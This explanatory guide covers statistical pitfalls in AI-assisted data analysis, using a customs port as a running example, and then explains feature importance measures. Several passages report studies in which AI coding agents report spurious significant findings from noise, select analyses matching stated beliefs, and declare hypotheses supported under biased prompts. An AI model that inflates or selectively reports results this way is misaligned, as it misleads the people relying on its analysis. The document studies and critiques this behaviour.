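**Cases and variables included.** When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of the 5,978 in the reference analysis. In at least six of those runs, the code excluded eyes that fell exactly on a cut-off. Using the researchers' detailed plan fixed this in nearly every run. However, the agent included the number of injections in the model, even though the plan explained why it should be left out. In four of the eight completed runs, the main estimate was 12–15% too low. The same mistakes recurred across independent runs, so agreement between runs would not have exposed them.

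### How many tests the tool ran

A tool that looks for anything related to contraband might test 40 variables. If none of them has any connection with it and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87.

On average there will be two such results. A report that mentions only those two looks the same as one from an analyst who tested two hypotheses and was right about both. The American Statistical Association's *Statement on Statistical Significance and P-values* (2016) lists full reporting as one of six principles for correcting common misuses.

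If the number of tests is known, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which multiplies each p-value by that number. With 40 tests, an original p-value must be below 0.00125 to be significant at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and accepts that result and all those before it. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5% or less.

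In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Adam Kucharski describes simulating a dataset of 100 people with five demographic and six behavioural characteristics, all of them random noise. He gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked for interesting patterns. The agent reported, with a graph, that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019) and that the gap between two groups at the extremes was especially stark (p = 0.007).

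Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, since the agent had compared a lot of things. The agent replied that it had run about 25 tests and had picked the two extreme groups after seeing the pattern. Multiplying 0.019 by 25 gives 0.475, so it withdrew the finding. But in a new session on the same data, the agent made the same kind of mistake. It reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001), along with two other patterns, and suggested a plausible reason for each. One of the other patterns was a correlation of −0.26 between screen time and daily steps among people aged 18 to 30. If the four age groups were about the same size, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

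Correcting for the number of tests would not have caught everything in this trial. The p-value of 0.0001 would remain significant after correcting for 25 tests, because 25 × 0.0001 is 0.0025. It is also hard to reconcile with the first session, in which the agent called p = 0.019 the strongest significant result in the same data. Perhaps the agent never compared men with women in the first session, or used an unsuitable test in one of the two sessions. The agent's reports don't explain the discrepancy, so someone would have to read the code. The first session's p = 0.007 has a smaller problem. The agent gave a t statistic of 2.68, which corresponds to a p-value of at least 0.0085 with at most 100 people in the comparison. The agent may have used the normal curve as a shortcut.

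This was an informal trial, but Gunsilius and colleagues found the same behaviour in a systematic one. They gave four leading coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Because the agents were asked for a positive finding, these rates don't apply to an agent that has to test one stated hypothesis. They suggest that "find me something interesting" is a bad instruction to give before asking for a p-value.

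Some agents corrected for multiple tests without being told to, but this didn't solve the problem. An agent that looks at a chart, drops 30 unpromising comparisons and formally tests 10 will correct for only those 10. The port should count the comparisons in the log, including tables and charts the agent looked at, and treat the total as a minimum.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require counting. It reruns the agent many times on random subsets of the data and records how often it chooses the same analysis again. If an agent chooses without regard to the results, it should pick the analysis equally often whether or not the subset makes it look significant. The selection multiplier λ compares how often the agent picks the analysis on subsets where its p-value is at least as small as the original with how often it picks it overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected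 p-value is

p(corrected) = λ × p.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. When rerun on subsets of the data, it chooses the same analysis 25% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the result looks at least that strong on the subset. Then λ is 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.4 = 0.072. In simulations, the method brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis consistently.

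The method requires running the agent many times, and the agent's choices have to be reasonably stable. It also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data and didn't change it in response to early results. It can't correct for a manager who keeps asking for another analysis until one comes out significant.

### How large the effect is

With enough data, even a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value. Suppose contraband turns up in 2.0% of 500,000 consignments at one port and 2.1% of 500,000 at another. The difference has a p-value of about 0.0004, the same as the p-value for first-time shippers. But first-time shippers had a contraband rate of 3.0%, compared with 1.75% for everyone else, while the two ports differ by one consignment in 1,000.

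Small samples cause the opposite problem. If inspectors find contraband in 4 of 200 consignments on one route and 10 of 200 on another, the p-value is about 0.10. A tool might summarise this as "no difference", but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rate 0.6 points lower on the second route to one 6.6 points higher. The data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one. For the two big ports, the interval for the difference is about 0.04 to 0.16 points, which rules out a difference large enough to justify moving staff.

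A tool should report the difference and its confidence interval in units the reader uses. The reader should decide beforehand how large a difference would change the decision.

### What a valid p-value still doesn't mean

Even a p-value that passes all these checks is not the probability that the finding is false. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, using a 5% threshold and tests that detect 80% of real effects (80% power).

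| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No effect | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 significant results, 45 (36%) are false, so it would be a serious mistake to read "p < 0.05" as "less than a 5% chance of being wrong". The share of false results depends heavily on how many of the hypotheses were true. If only 10 of the 1,000 were true, about 86% of the significant results would be false. AI analysts make it easy to test unlikely ideas, so this share may well rise as people use these tools more.

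Experts misread p-values too. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, describe a study in which Haller and Krauss showed psychology students and academics a result with p = 0.01 and six false statements about what it meant. None of the 44 students recognised all six as false. Only 4 of the 39 academics who didn't teach statistics did, along with 6 of the 30 who taught it.

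McShane, Gal and Duhachek tested whether language models make another common mistake, treating results on either side of 0.05 as different in kind. In August and September 2024 they gave 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude three questions that earlier research had put to academics, and they later added OpenAI's o3 Mini. They changed only the p-value and asked each version 100 times.

The first question asked for a description of a study in which one group of patients lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5. The p-value doesn't affect which group lived longer. The other two questions were about a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. One asked which drug gave a new patient the better chance of recovery, and the other asked which to recommend. This table shows how many answers in 100 were correct when the p-value was just below 0.05 and when it was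 just above. The results for the first question are from the version that didn't remind the model to consider only the patients in the study.

| Model | Description, 0.049 / 0.051 | Prediction, 0.049 / 0.051 | Recommendation, 0.049 / 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 / 94 | 100 / 31 | 100 / 99 |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 7 |
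| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| o3 Mini | 100 / 94 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 18 |

McShane and colleagues count "Drug A" as the correct answer to the prediction question at any p-value because, without prior information favouring either drug, the probability that A is better is 1 − p/2. That probability is 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when it is 0.051, so even a cautious reader who would prefer the answer "cannot be determined" has no sensible reason to answer the two cases differently.

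Adding the American Statistical Association's principles to the prompt did not reliably help, even though one of them warns against relying only on a threshold. When the prompt included all six principles, ChatGPT 4o's correct predictions at a p-value of 0.051 fell from 31 to 3. When it included only the principle about thresholds, o3 Mini's rose from 0 to 37. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better, and Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the study, did best of the models in the table. All these models are now old, so the results don't show how current ones behave.

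A user can repeat the test on a current tool in a few minutes. The port could give its AI analyst the same table of results twice, once with a p-value of 0.049 and once with 0.051, and compare the conclusions. If the first conclusion is that first-time shippers carry more contraband and the second is that there is no difference, a person should write the interpretation.

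## Finding out how much the result depends on the analysis chosen

A p-value can pass every check in the previous section and still depend on a choice that another competent analyst would have made differently. It measures how easily chance could produce the result under one fixed analysis, not how the result would change if the analyst had kept other cases, defined a variable differently or adjusted for something else.

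The port's finding about first-time shippers could easily have this weakness. Suppose the port has two routes:

| Route | First-time shippers with contraband | Others with contraband |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 54 of 1,500 (3.6%) | 68 of 2,000 (3.4%) |
| Southern | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 72 of 6,000 (1.2%) |
| Both | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 140 of 8,000 (1.75%) |

Comparing the totals gives the p-value of 0.0004, but comparing shippers only with others on the same route gives about 0.8. Both calculations are correct. One analyst can argue that the port must adjust for route, or it will blame new shippers for using a risky route. Another can argue that smugglers choose the northern route on purpose, so adjusting for it removes part of what the port wants to measure.

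The best-known demonstration with real data is a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, who gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93).

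Such studies are rare because they take so much work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, estimate that one on financial markets took 343 researchers and about 27 person-years. AI analysts can now produce hundreds of analyses in a day or so. This makes it as easy to find out how much a result depends on the analysis chosen as it is to keep running analyses until one gives the desired answer.

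### How the wording of a request changes the answer

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran the largest experiment on this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They used three datasets, each with one hypothesis to test: the football data, a trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and a US election survey about television news and political views. They also fixed the exact quantity to estimate, so that agents couldn't get different results merely by measuring different things.

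Four models, all from 2025, received five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The other two told the agent to look for support for the hypothesis, either within ordinary research practice or more aggressively. A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or a missing measure of uncertainty. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

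In all three datasets, the share of runs in which the hypothesis was judged supported was lowest when the prompt described it as implausible and highest when the prompt instructed an aggressive search. The gap was 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming trial. Most of the gap came from the instruction to search, and describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

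The audit narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. It rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two prompts that asked for support, compared with 21–23% under the other three. Even among the television analyses that passed, some estimates were positive and others negative. The auditor was also one of the four models that produced the analyses, so it may have missed some of the same problems they did.

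The port's tool may therefore give one answer to an officer who asks it to "show that first-time shippers are riskier" and another to an officer who asks it to test whether they are, and both analyses may look sound. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their prompts along with their code and data.

### Two ways a belief can affect the result

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could have a large effect even when nobody asked the agent to look for support for it. They tested this on four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether a certain balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents a short paragraph stating one belief and another 20 a paragraph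 stating the opposing belief, and told all 40 to analyse the data rigorously.

Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report as its finding. On all four questions, the two groups' findings differed in the direction of their beliefs. For immigration, the gap between the groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey.

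The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, although the gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008. Since both groups had the same shuffled data, the difference must have come from how they analysed it.

Beliefs affected the results through **exploration**, the choice of which analyses to try. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, then diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. In one pair of sessions, both agents got a similar negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent told to expect harm from immigration took it as consistent evidence of harm, but the other attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. At the port, an officer who already suspects first-time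 shippers might stop at p = 0.0004, while one who doesn't might keep testing until the route explains the difference.

Beliefs also affected **selection**, the choice of which analysis to report. On every question, the final reports matched the agents' stated beliefs more closely than the average analysis in the tenth round did. So two officers with different beliefs could run the same 100 analyses and report different ones.

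Reviewers could not be expected to catch this, because they saw a summary of the one reported analysis without the other 99. They could judge whether a careful analyst might have chosen that analysis, but could not tell why the agent chose it. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%) as free of major errors. When people with doctoral-level statistical training judged 40 of the reports, a majority passed 31 (78%).

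### Why other studies found more stable results

Other experiments found that stated beliefs mattered much less. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, tested the same immigration question with newer models, running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each under every prompt. When the prompt said the agent believed immigration reduces support for social policy, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 5 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under the neutral prompt. Codex did so in 4 runs, compared with 3 under the neutral prompt. The estimates also changed little.

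Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions for *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026). According to Miao and colleagues, the study found that ordinary or one-sided framing caused only modest shifts, but explicit prompting could lead agents to search for inflated estimates.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement:

| Study | Beliefs compared | How the agent worked | What the researchers compared |
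|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Plausible against implausible | One complete analysis for a fixed quantity | The verdict and main result |
| Miao and colleagues | Two opposing beliefs | 100 models over ten rounds, then one choice | The chosen result |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | One belief against a neutral prompt | A written plan, then as many models as the agent wanted | All the models, and the verdict |

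Opposing beliefs should produce a wider gap than one belief compared with a neutral prompt, but the long search probably matters more. Miao and colleagues saw almost no gap in the first round, so an experiment with little searching might have missed the effect. Comparing all the models an agent ran, as Alizadeh and colleagues did, also hides any bias in which model the agent would have picked as its main result. With 20 runs per prompt, a real rise in support from 10% to 25% would often go undetected.

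Miao and colleagues tested two other explanations. The gap remained similar when they fixed in advance which quantity to estimate, and when they replaced Claude Code with Codex. But none of these experiments varied both the stated belief and the length of the search, so it is still a reasonable guess that searching has an effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues found a different problem when they told agents to select results that favoured the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of its verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. Under the neutral prompt, half of Claude Code's conclusions cited a rule it had written beforehand, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and significant. Under the biased prompt, only two did. Most of the biased runs avoided stating a rule rather than relaxing one. The port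 should therefore write down what would count as support before the tool runs, and check the verdict against the numbers afterwards.

### Drawing a specification curve

A specification curve shows the results of many analysis paths, or specifications, side by side. For first-time shippers, the port could make one as follows:

1. List the choices on which competent analysts might differ. Suppose there are two definitions of "first-time", three sets of adjustments (none, route, or route and cargo type), two ways of handling cargo in transit, and two ways of calculating the standard error. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications.
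2. Remove any that are invalid, and record the reason, before seeing results.
3. Run all the rest.
4. Sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them with their confidence intervals. Below each one, mark the choices that produced it.
5. For each choice, compare the results under its different options.

Suppose 22 of the 24 specifications show more contraband among first-time shippers, but the difference is significant in only 8. If those are the 8 that don't adjust for route, the definition of "first-time" and the treatment of transit cargo hardly matter, so the port can concentrate on the route.

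Gao and Xiao automated this process and applied it to ten published studies from a management journal. One agent listed the possible choices. A second ruled out invalid ones before anyone had calculated an estimate, a third ran the analyses, and a fourth reviewed the code. The reviews caught five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy. The median cost was $56 per study, with about three hours of agent time.

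The agents reproduced every study's original estimates, but the results varied widely across 1,755 specifications. Depending on the study and outcome, between 0% and 78% of specifications gave a significant effect in the published direction. Specifications usually preserved the direction more often than the significance. Five studies included a specific claim about their own robustness that their data did not support. For example, one reported that grouping the data at a different level made no difference, but all its main results lost significance when the agents tried it. The ten studies were not a random sample, so they don't show how common such problems are.

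A high share of significant specifications doesn't prove that a result is sound, either, because the specifications may share a flaw. In one study, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 failed a check that looked for the effect before its supposed cause had occurred, when there should have been none.

### Keeping the paths that nobody reported

A specification curve can cover only the choices someone thought to list. A full log can reveal others if it includes the code and the analyses the agent tried and discarded.

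Written reports leave out many of the decisions made in an analysis. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) examined 204 of the AI analyses of the football data from Bertran and colleagues' experiment, along with scripts from 19 of the original human teams. From the reports alone, they could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and 53% of those in the humans' code. A fixed list of choices also misses many decisions. When Bertran and colleagues tried to sort 1,120 decisions from the AI analyses into 21 types, about a third didn't fit any of them.

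Small omissions from a description of methods can prevent an exact reproduction. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study. Given only the description of its methods, the agents matched about 1% or fewer exactly, though they got the direction and significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex). Given the original code, they reproduced nearly all of them. The description left out, among other details, how the original researchers had treated people who did not answer the question about their income.

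The session log the port already needs to check p-values should therefore also include the prompt, the discarded specifications and the tool's reason for choosing the one it reported. Someone can then check whether the reported result is typical of the results the tool produced.

### Measuring how unusual the reported result is

Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"). While a p-value considers what other data might have shown, an m-value keeps the data fixed and considers what other analyses might have shown. For a claim with a direction chosen in advance, such as "first-time shippers carry more contraband", it is

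m = Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀],

where t₀ is the reported result, A is an analysis path drawn at random from the acceptable ones, and T(A) is the result that path gives on the same data. A small m-value means that few acceptable paths give a result as strong as the reported one.

Nobody can list every acceptable path, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

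1. Create AI analysts with opposing beliefs, plus some with no stated belief.
2. Have each one run many analyses of the same data, and log them all.
3. Have a different model review every analysis, and discard those with major errors.
4. Count how many of the rest give a result at least as strong as the reported one.

If 30 of 1,000 paths do, m = 0.03. When the direction wasn't fixed in advance, the two-sided version doubles the share in the smaller tail, which gives 0.06 here. A report should state which version it uses.

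If the 1,000 paths were independent, the standard error of this estimate would be

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.005,

so the true value would probably lie between 0.02 and 0.04. But 1,000 paths from ten agents are not independent, because each agent tends to build on its own earlier choices. Miao and colleagues therefore measure the uncertainty by resampling whole runs instead of single paths.

For the immigration question, the researchers collected about 6,000 specifications for about $100, and 4,392 passed review. The choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

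They then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that human teams had reported. If the human results were typical of the agents' results, about 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human ones had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. They may be right, but people might simply analyse data differently from agents. About 20% of the human specifications used a family of methods that the agents never tried. Those methods could produce results that are unusual compared with the agents' results, even if nobody chose the methods for what they would show.

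An m-value of 0.03 also doesn't mean that the finding is probably false. In the eye-disease study from the previous section, none of the 27 original runs tested an important assumption of the statistical model. An analyst who tested it and chose a better model might get a very different result, and thus a low m-value, because the common analysis was wrong.

### Who decides which paths count

The m-value and the specification curve both depend on which analyses are in the collection and how often each kind appears. Gao and Xiao tested whether AI agents sample analyses fairly by giving 150 Claude Code agents US stock-market data and questions similar to those in the earlier human study of financial markets. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the task may have encouraged this, but an m-value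 based on these agents' analyses would still leave out the most common human method.

Different models also tend to choose different analyses. On a question about trends in trading volume, agents could measure volume as the number of shares traded or their value in dollars. The typical estimate was a fall of 4.6% a year using shares and a rise of 6.1% a year using dollar value. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents used shares, compared with 34 of the 35 Codex agents. The median estimate among the Claude agents was a rise of about 5.8% a year, so a claimed rise of that size would have a one-sided m-value of about 0.5 when compared with their estimates. The only Codex agent that used dollar value also found a rise of 5.8%. If none of the other 34 found a larger rise, the same claim would have an m-value of 1/35, or about 0.03, when compared with the Codex estimates.

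Other results are more reassuring. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their immigration collection with Codex, the two m-values for each human result were on the same side of 0.05 in 93% of cases. But they had told both agents to vary the same seven kinds of choice, which probably made the collections more alike.

Gao and Xiao also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a second company, repeat their whole assessment of the ten published studies. The two assessments agreed on 66% of the choices they both covered, and reached the same overall verdict on six studies. Most of the disagreements were about which significance test to use. In one study, the second model left out adjustment for an existing trend, and 46% of its specifications supported the published result, compared with 10% in the first assessment. In every such case that Gao and Xiao saw, leaving out a choice made the published result look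 stronger. They recommend combining the lists of choices from several models.

Asking agents to review one another is a poor way to decide what belongs in the collection. Written AI reviews barely changed the spread of the stock-market results. Showing agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread sharply in many cases, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollar value switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollar value.

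AI screening for major errors is also less reliable than the high pass rates suggest. In Miao and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 28 of 40 analyses (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time. The human reviewers didn't agree closely with one another either.

Counting each specification equally also makes the share of significant results depend on how many variants of each analysis are included. If an agent added three more ways of adjusting for route to the port's list, there would be 48 specifications instead of 24. If all the new ones were insignificant, the share of significant results would fall from 33% to 17%, though nobody had learned anything new about shippers. Someone could add insignificant variants to make a result look weaker, or variants of a favourable analysis to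 make it look stronger.

People who know the subject therefore have to approve the list of choices, preferably before they see any results. At the port, a customs officer has to approve it as well as a statistician, since the statistician may not know why new shippers use the northern route. They should combine suggestions from at least two companies' models, record what they rejected and why, and publish the list with any m-value.

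They can also remove some choices by asking a more precise question. The port should compare shippers on the same route if it wants to know whether first-time status helps pick consignments for inspection once the route is known, and use the totals if it wants to know how much contraband arrives with first-time shippers overall. Bertran and colleagues found that a detailed specification can narrow the results considerably. When they gave agents one human team's written method for the football data and let them depart from it for good reason, the estimates clustered around that team's original result.

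## Choosing a feature importance measure

A ranking of inputs depends on the method used to produce it, much as a p-value depends on the choices made in the analysis. "Importance" can mean at least four things, so the port should decide which one it wants to know before asking for a ranking.

| Question | Example at the port | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| What moved this one score? | Why did consignment 4,417 score 0.8? | Shapley values or a local surrogate model |
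| What does the model rely on overall? | Which column would do the most damage if its data became scrambled? | Permutation importance |
| What carries information about the outcome? | Could the port stop collecting declared values? | Leaving the feature out and refitting |
| What would change the outcome if altered? | Would a new rule for first-time shippers reduce smuggling? | None of these without causal assumptions |

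*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for these measures, adds that a score can describe one fitted model, the models that a training method tends to produce, or the relationship in the data. A score for the fitted model is enough to audit that model. A claim about shippers in general needs more support, such as similar results from models trained on other samples.

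### Shuffling a feature or leaving it out

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when someone scrambles one column of its data. To calculate it for route, the port would proceed as follows:

1. Measure the tool's average error on consignments that its developers did not use in training.
2. Shuffle the route column, so that each consignment gets another one's route, and leave the other columns alone.
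3. Score the altered data with the same tool and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one.
5. Repeat with other random shuffles and average the results.

As a formula, the importance of feature j is

PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where f is the model, Y is the outcome, L is a measure of error, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled column and X₋ⱼ is all the other columns. The port's tool has a Brier score of 0.0154. If shuffling the routes raises it to 0.0180, route has an importance of 0.0026.

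Shuffling a feature's values takes little compute because nobody has to retrain the model. But it can create consignments that could not exist, such as a container of feathers with a declared weight of 28 tonnes. The training data contained nothing like them, so the model's errors on them may be a poor guide to how it performs on real cargo. Conditional permutation, which Salem's test uses, avoids this by choosing only replacement values that fit the rest of the record. Unlike ordinary shuffling, it measures what a feature adds once the others are known.

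The refitting method trains a new model without the feature and compares the two models' errors:

LOCOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here f₋ⱼ is the model trained without feature j, and the abbreviation stands for "leave one covariate out". A tool with 20 features needs 20 extra models, or more if training involves randomness. From these models, the port learns what it would lose if it stopped collecting each feature. The result depends on the training method, because a poor method may miss information in the data. Chance can also produce a small difference in either measure, which the next section covers.

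### Shapley values

Neither measure explains a single score, so many tools use Shapley values for that. These values come from a 1953 method for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between one consignment's score and the average score.

Suppose the port's tool used only route and cargo type. Its average score is 0.03. With route fixed at consignment 4,417's value, the average is 0.10. With only cargo type fixed, it is 0.05, and with both fixed it is 0.80. The contribution of each feature depends on which comes first:

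| Order | Route adds | Cargo type adds |
|---|---|---|
| Route, then cargo type | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Cargo type, then route | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The two values sum to 0.77, the gap between 0.80 and 0.03. Most of that gap comes from the combination of this route with this cargo, and Shapley values divide the effect of a combination equally between the features in it. A reader who sees only "route 0.41, cargo type 0.36" can't tell that either one alone would have produced a low score.

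With d features, the general formula is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of features that excludes j, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the average score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. Twenty features have about a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample of them, though a faster exact method exists for decision trees. The best-known software is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

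The phrase "when only the features in S are known" has two common meanings:

- **Features treated as independent:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The software keeps the features in S at this consignment's values and fills in the rest from consignments chosen at random.
- **Conditional on the others:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The software fills in the rest only with values that tend to accompany the known ones.

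Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version but used the independent version as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the better definition. Changing one input to a program leaves its other inputs unchanged, so the independent version correctly describes how each input affects the output. The conditional version can assign importance to a feature that the model does not use, because that feature is correlated with one that it does use.

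Some researchers want a measure to credit features that a tool does not use directly. If a tool does not use shippers' nationality but relies on a route that nearly reveals it, conditional Shapley values will give nationality some of the credit, which could alert an auditor to the problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the disagreement over this approach and the practical drawback of each choice. The conditional version needs an extra model of how the features relate to one another, while the independent version scores unrealistic combinations of feature values, as permutation importance does.

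Shapley values can also describe how much a model relies on each feature overall. A version called SAGE divides the model's total reduction in error among the features, rather than one score.

### Local surrogates and gradients

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple one. It creates many slightly altered copies of consignment 4,417, scores them with the tool, and fits a linear model to the results. One common form chooses the coefficients b that minimise

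Σᵢ wᵢ [f(zᵢ) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ]² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²,

where zᵢ is the i-th altered copy, wᵢ is larger for copies closer to the original, and λ is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Each coefficient is a slope, or how much the score changes per unit of the feature nearby.

The result depends on what counts as "nearby". Suppose the tool's score jumps when declared weight passes 28 tonnes, and a container's declared weight is 26 tonnes. If the altered copies differ from it by at most one tonne, LIME will show that weight has no effect. If they differ by up to five tonnes, LIME will show that heavier containers score higher.

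For images and text, developers often use gradients, which are slopes calculated directly from a neural network. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, or in each number that represents a word. It can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the slope is only 0.034, although moving x from 0 to 1 raised the output by 0.993. Integrated gradients correct this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input:

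IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

In the example, this recovers the full 0.993. However, any pixel that matches the reference gets an importance score of zero. If the reference is a black image, a dark gap in an X-ray scan of a container would score zero, even if the tool flagged the scan because of that gap.

### Two copies of the same feature

These measures can differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose the port records each container's declared weight in both tonnes and pounds, and a model uses the two figures to predict the actual weight. The port standardises all three quantities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two declared weights are then identical, and the actual weight equals them apart from some random noise.

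One model uses only the tonnes column, another uses only the pounds column, and a third uses half of each. All three make identical predictions for every real container. The table gives the importance of the tonnes column first, then that of the pounds column. The Shapley values are for a container with both features at 1.

| Measure | Tonnes model | Pounds model | Half-and-half model |
|---|---|---|---|
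| Permutation (added squared error) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Leaving out and refitting | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley, treated as independent | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley, conditional | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

**Permutation** shows which columns each model uses. Shuffling the tonnes column gives the tonnes model another container's weight. The average squared difference between two unrelated standardised values is 1 + 1 = 2, so the error grows by 2. In the half-and-half model, the unshuffled pounds column still supplies half of the prediction, so the prediction is off by half as much and the squared error grows by a quarter as much, or 0.5. Shuffling only the pounds column also adds 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, but shuffling both columns together, so that they still match, would add 2. Permuting one feature at a time therefore understates how much this model relies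 on weight.

**Refitting** gives zero everywhere because a model trained without one column can use the other. This correctly shows that the port could drop either column, but it could not drop both. A model trained with neither column would always predict the average weight, which would increase its squared error by 1. Shuffling increases it by 2 because it gives the model wrong weights, which lead to larger errors than predicting the average. Conditional permutation would also give zeros, since the pounds column leaves only one plausible value for tonnes.

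**Shapley values with features treated as independent** reflect how the model calculates its prediction. The average prediction is 0 and this container's prediction is 1. In the tonnes model, fixing the tonnes column moves the prediction from 0 to 1 and fixing the pounds column doesn't change it, so tonnes gets all the credit.

**Conditional Shapley values** credit each column for the information it carries about the prediction. Knowing either column reveals the other, so whichever comes first moves the expected prediction from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each column comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets 0.5. Since the three models make the same predictions for real containers, this measure can't distinguish between them.

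An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the tonnes feed failed needs permutation importance or independent Shapley values. Someone deciding which columns to keep needs to refit the model without the columns they might drop.

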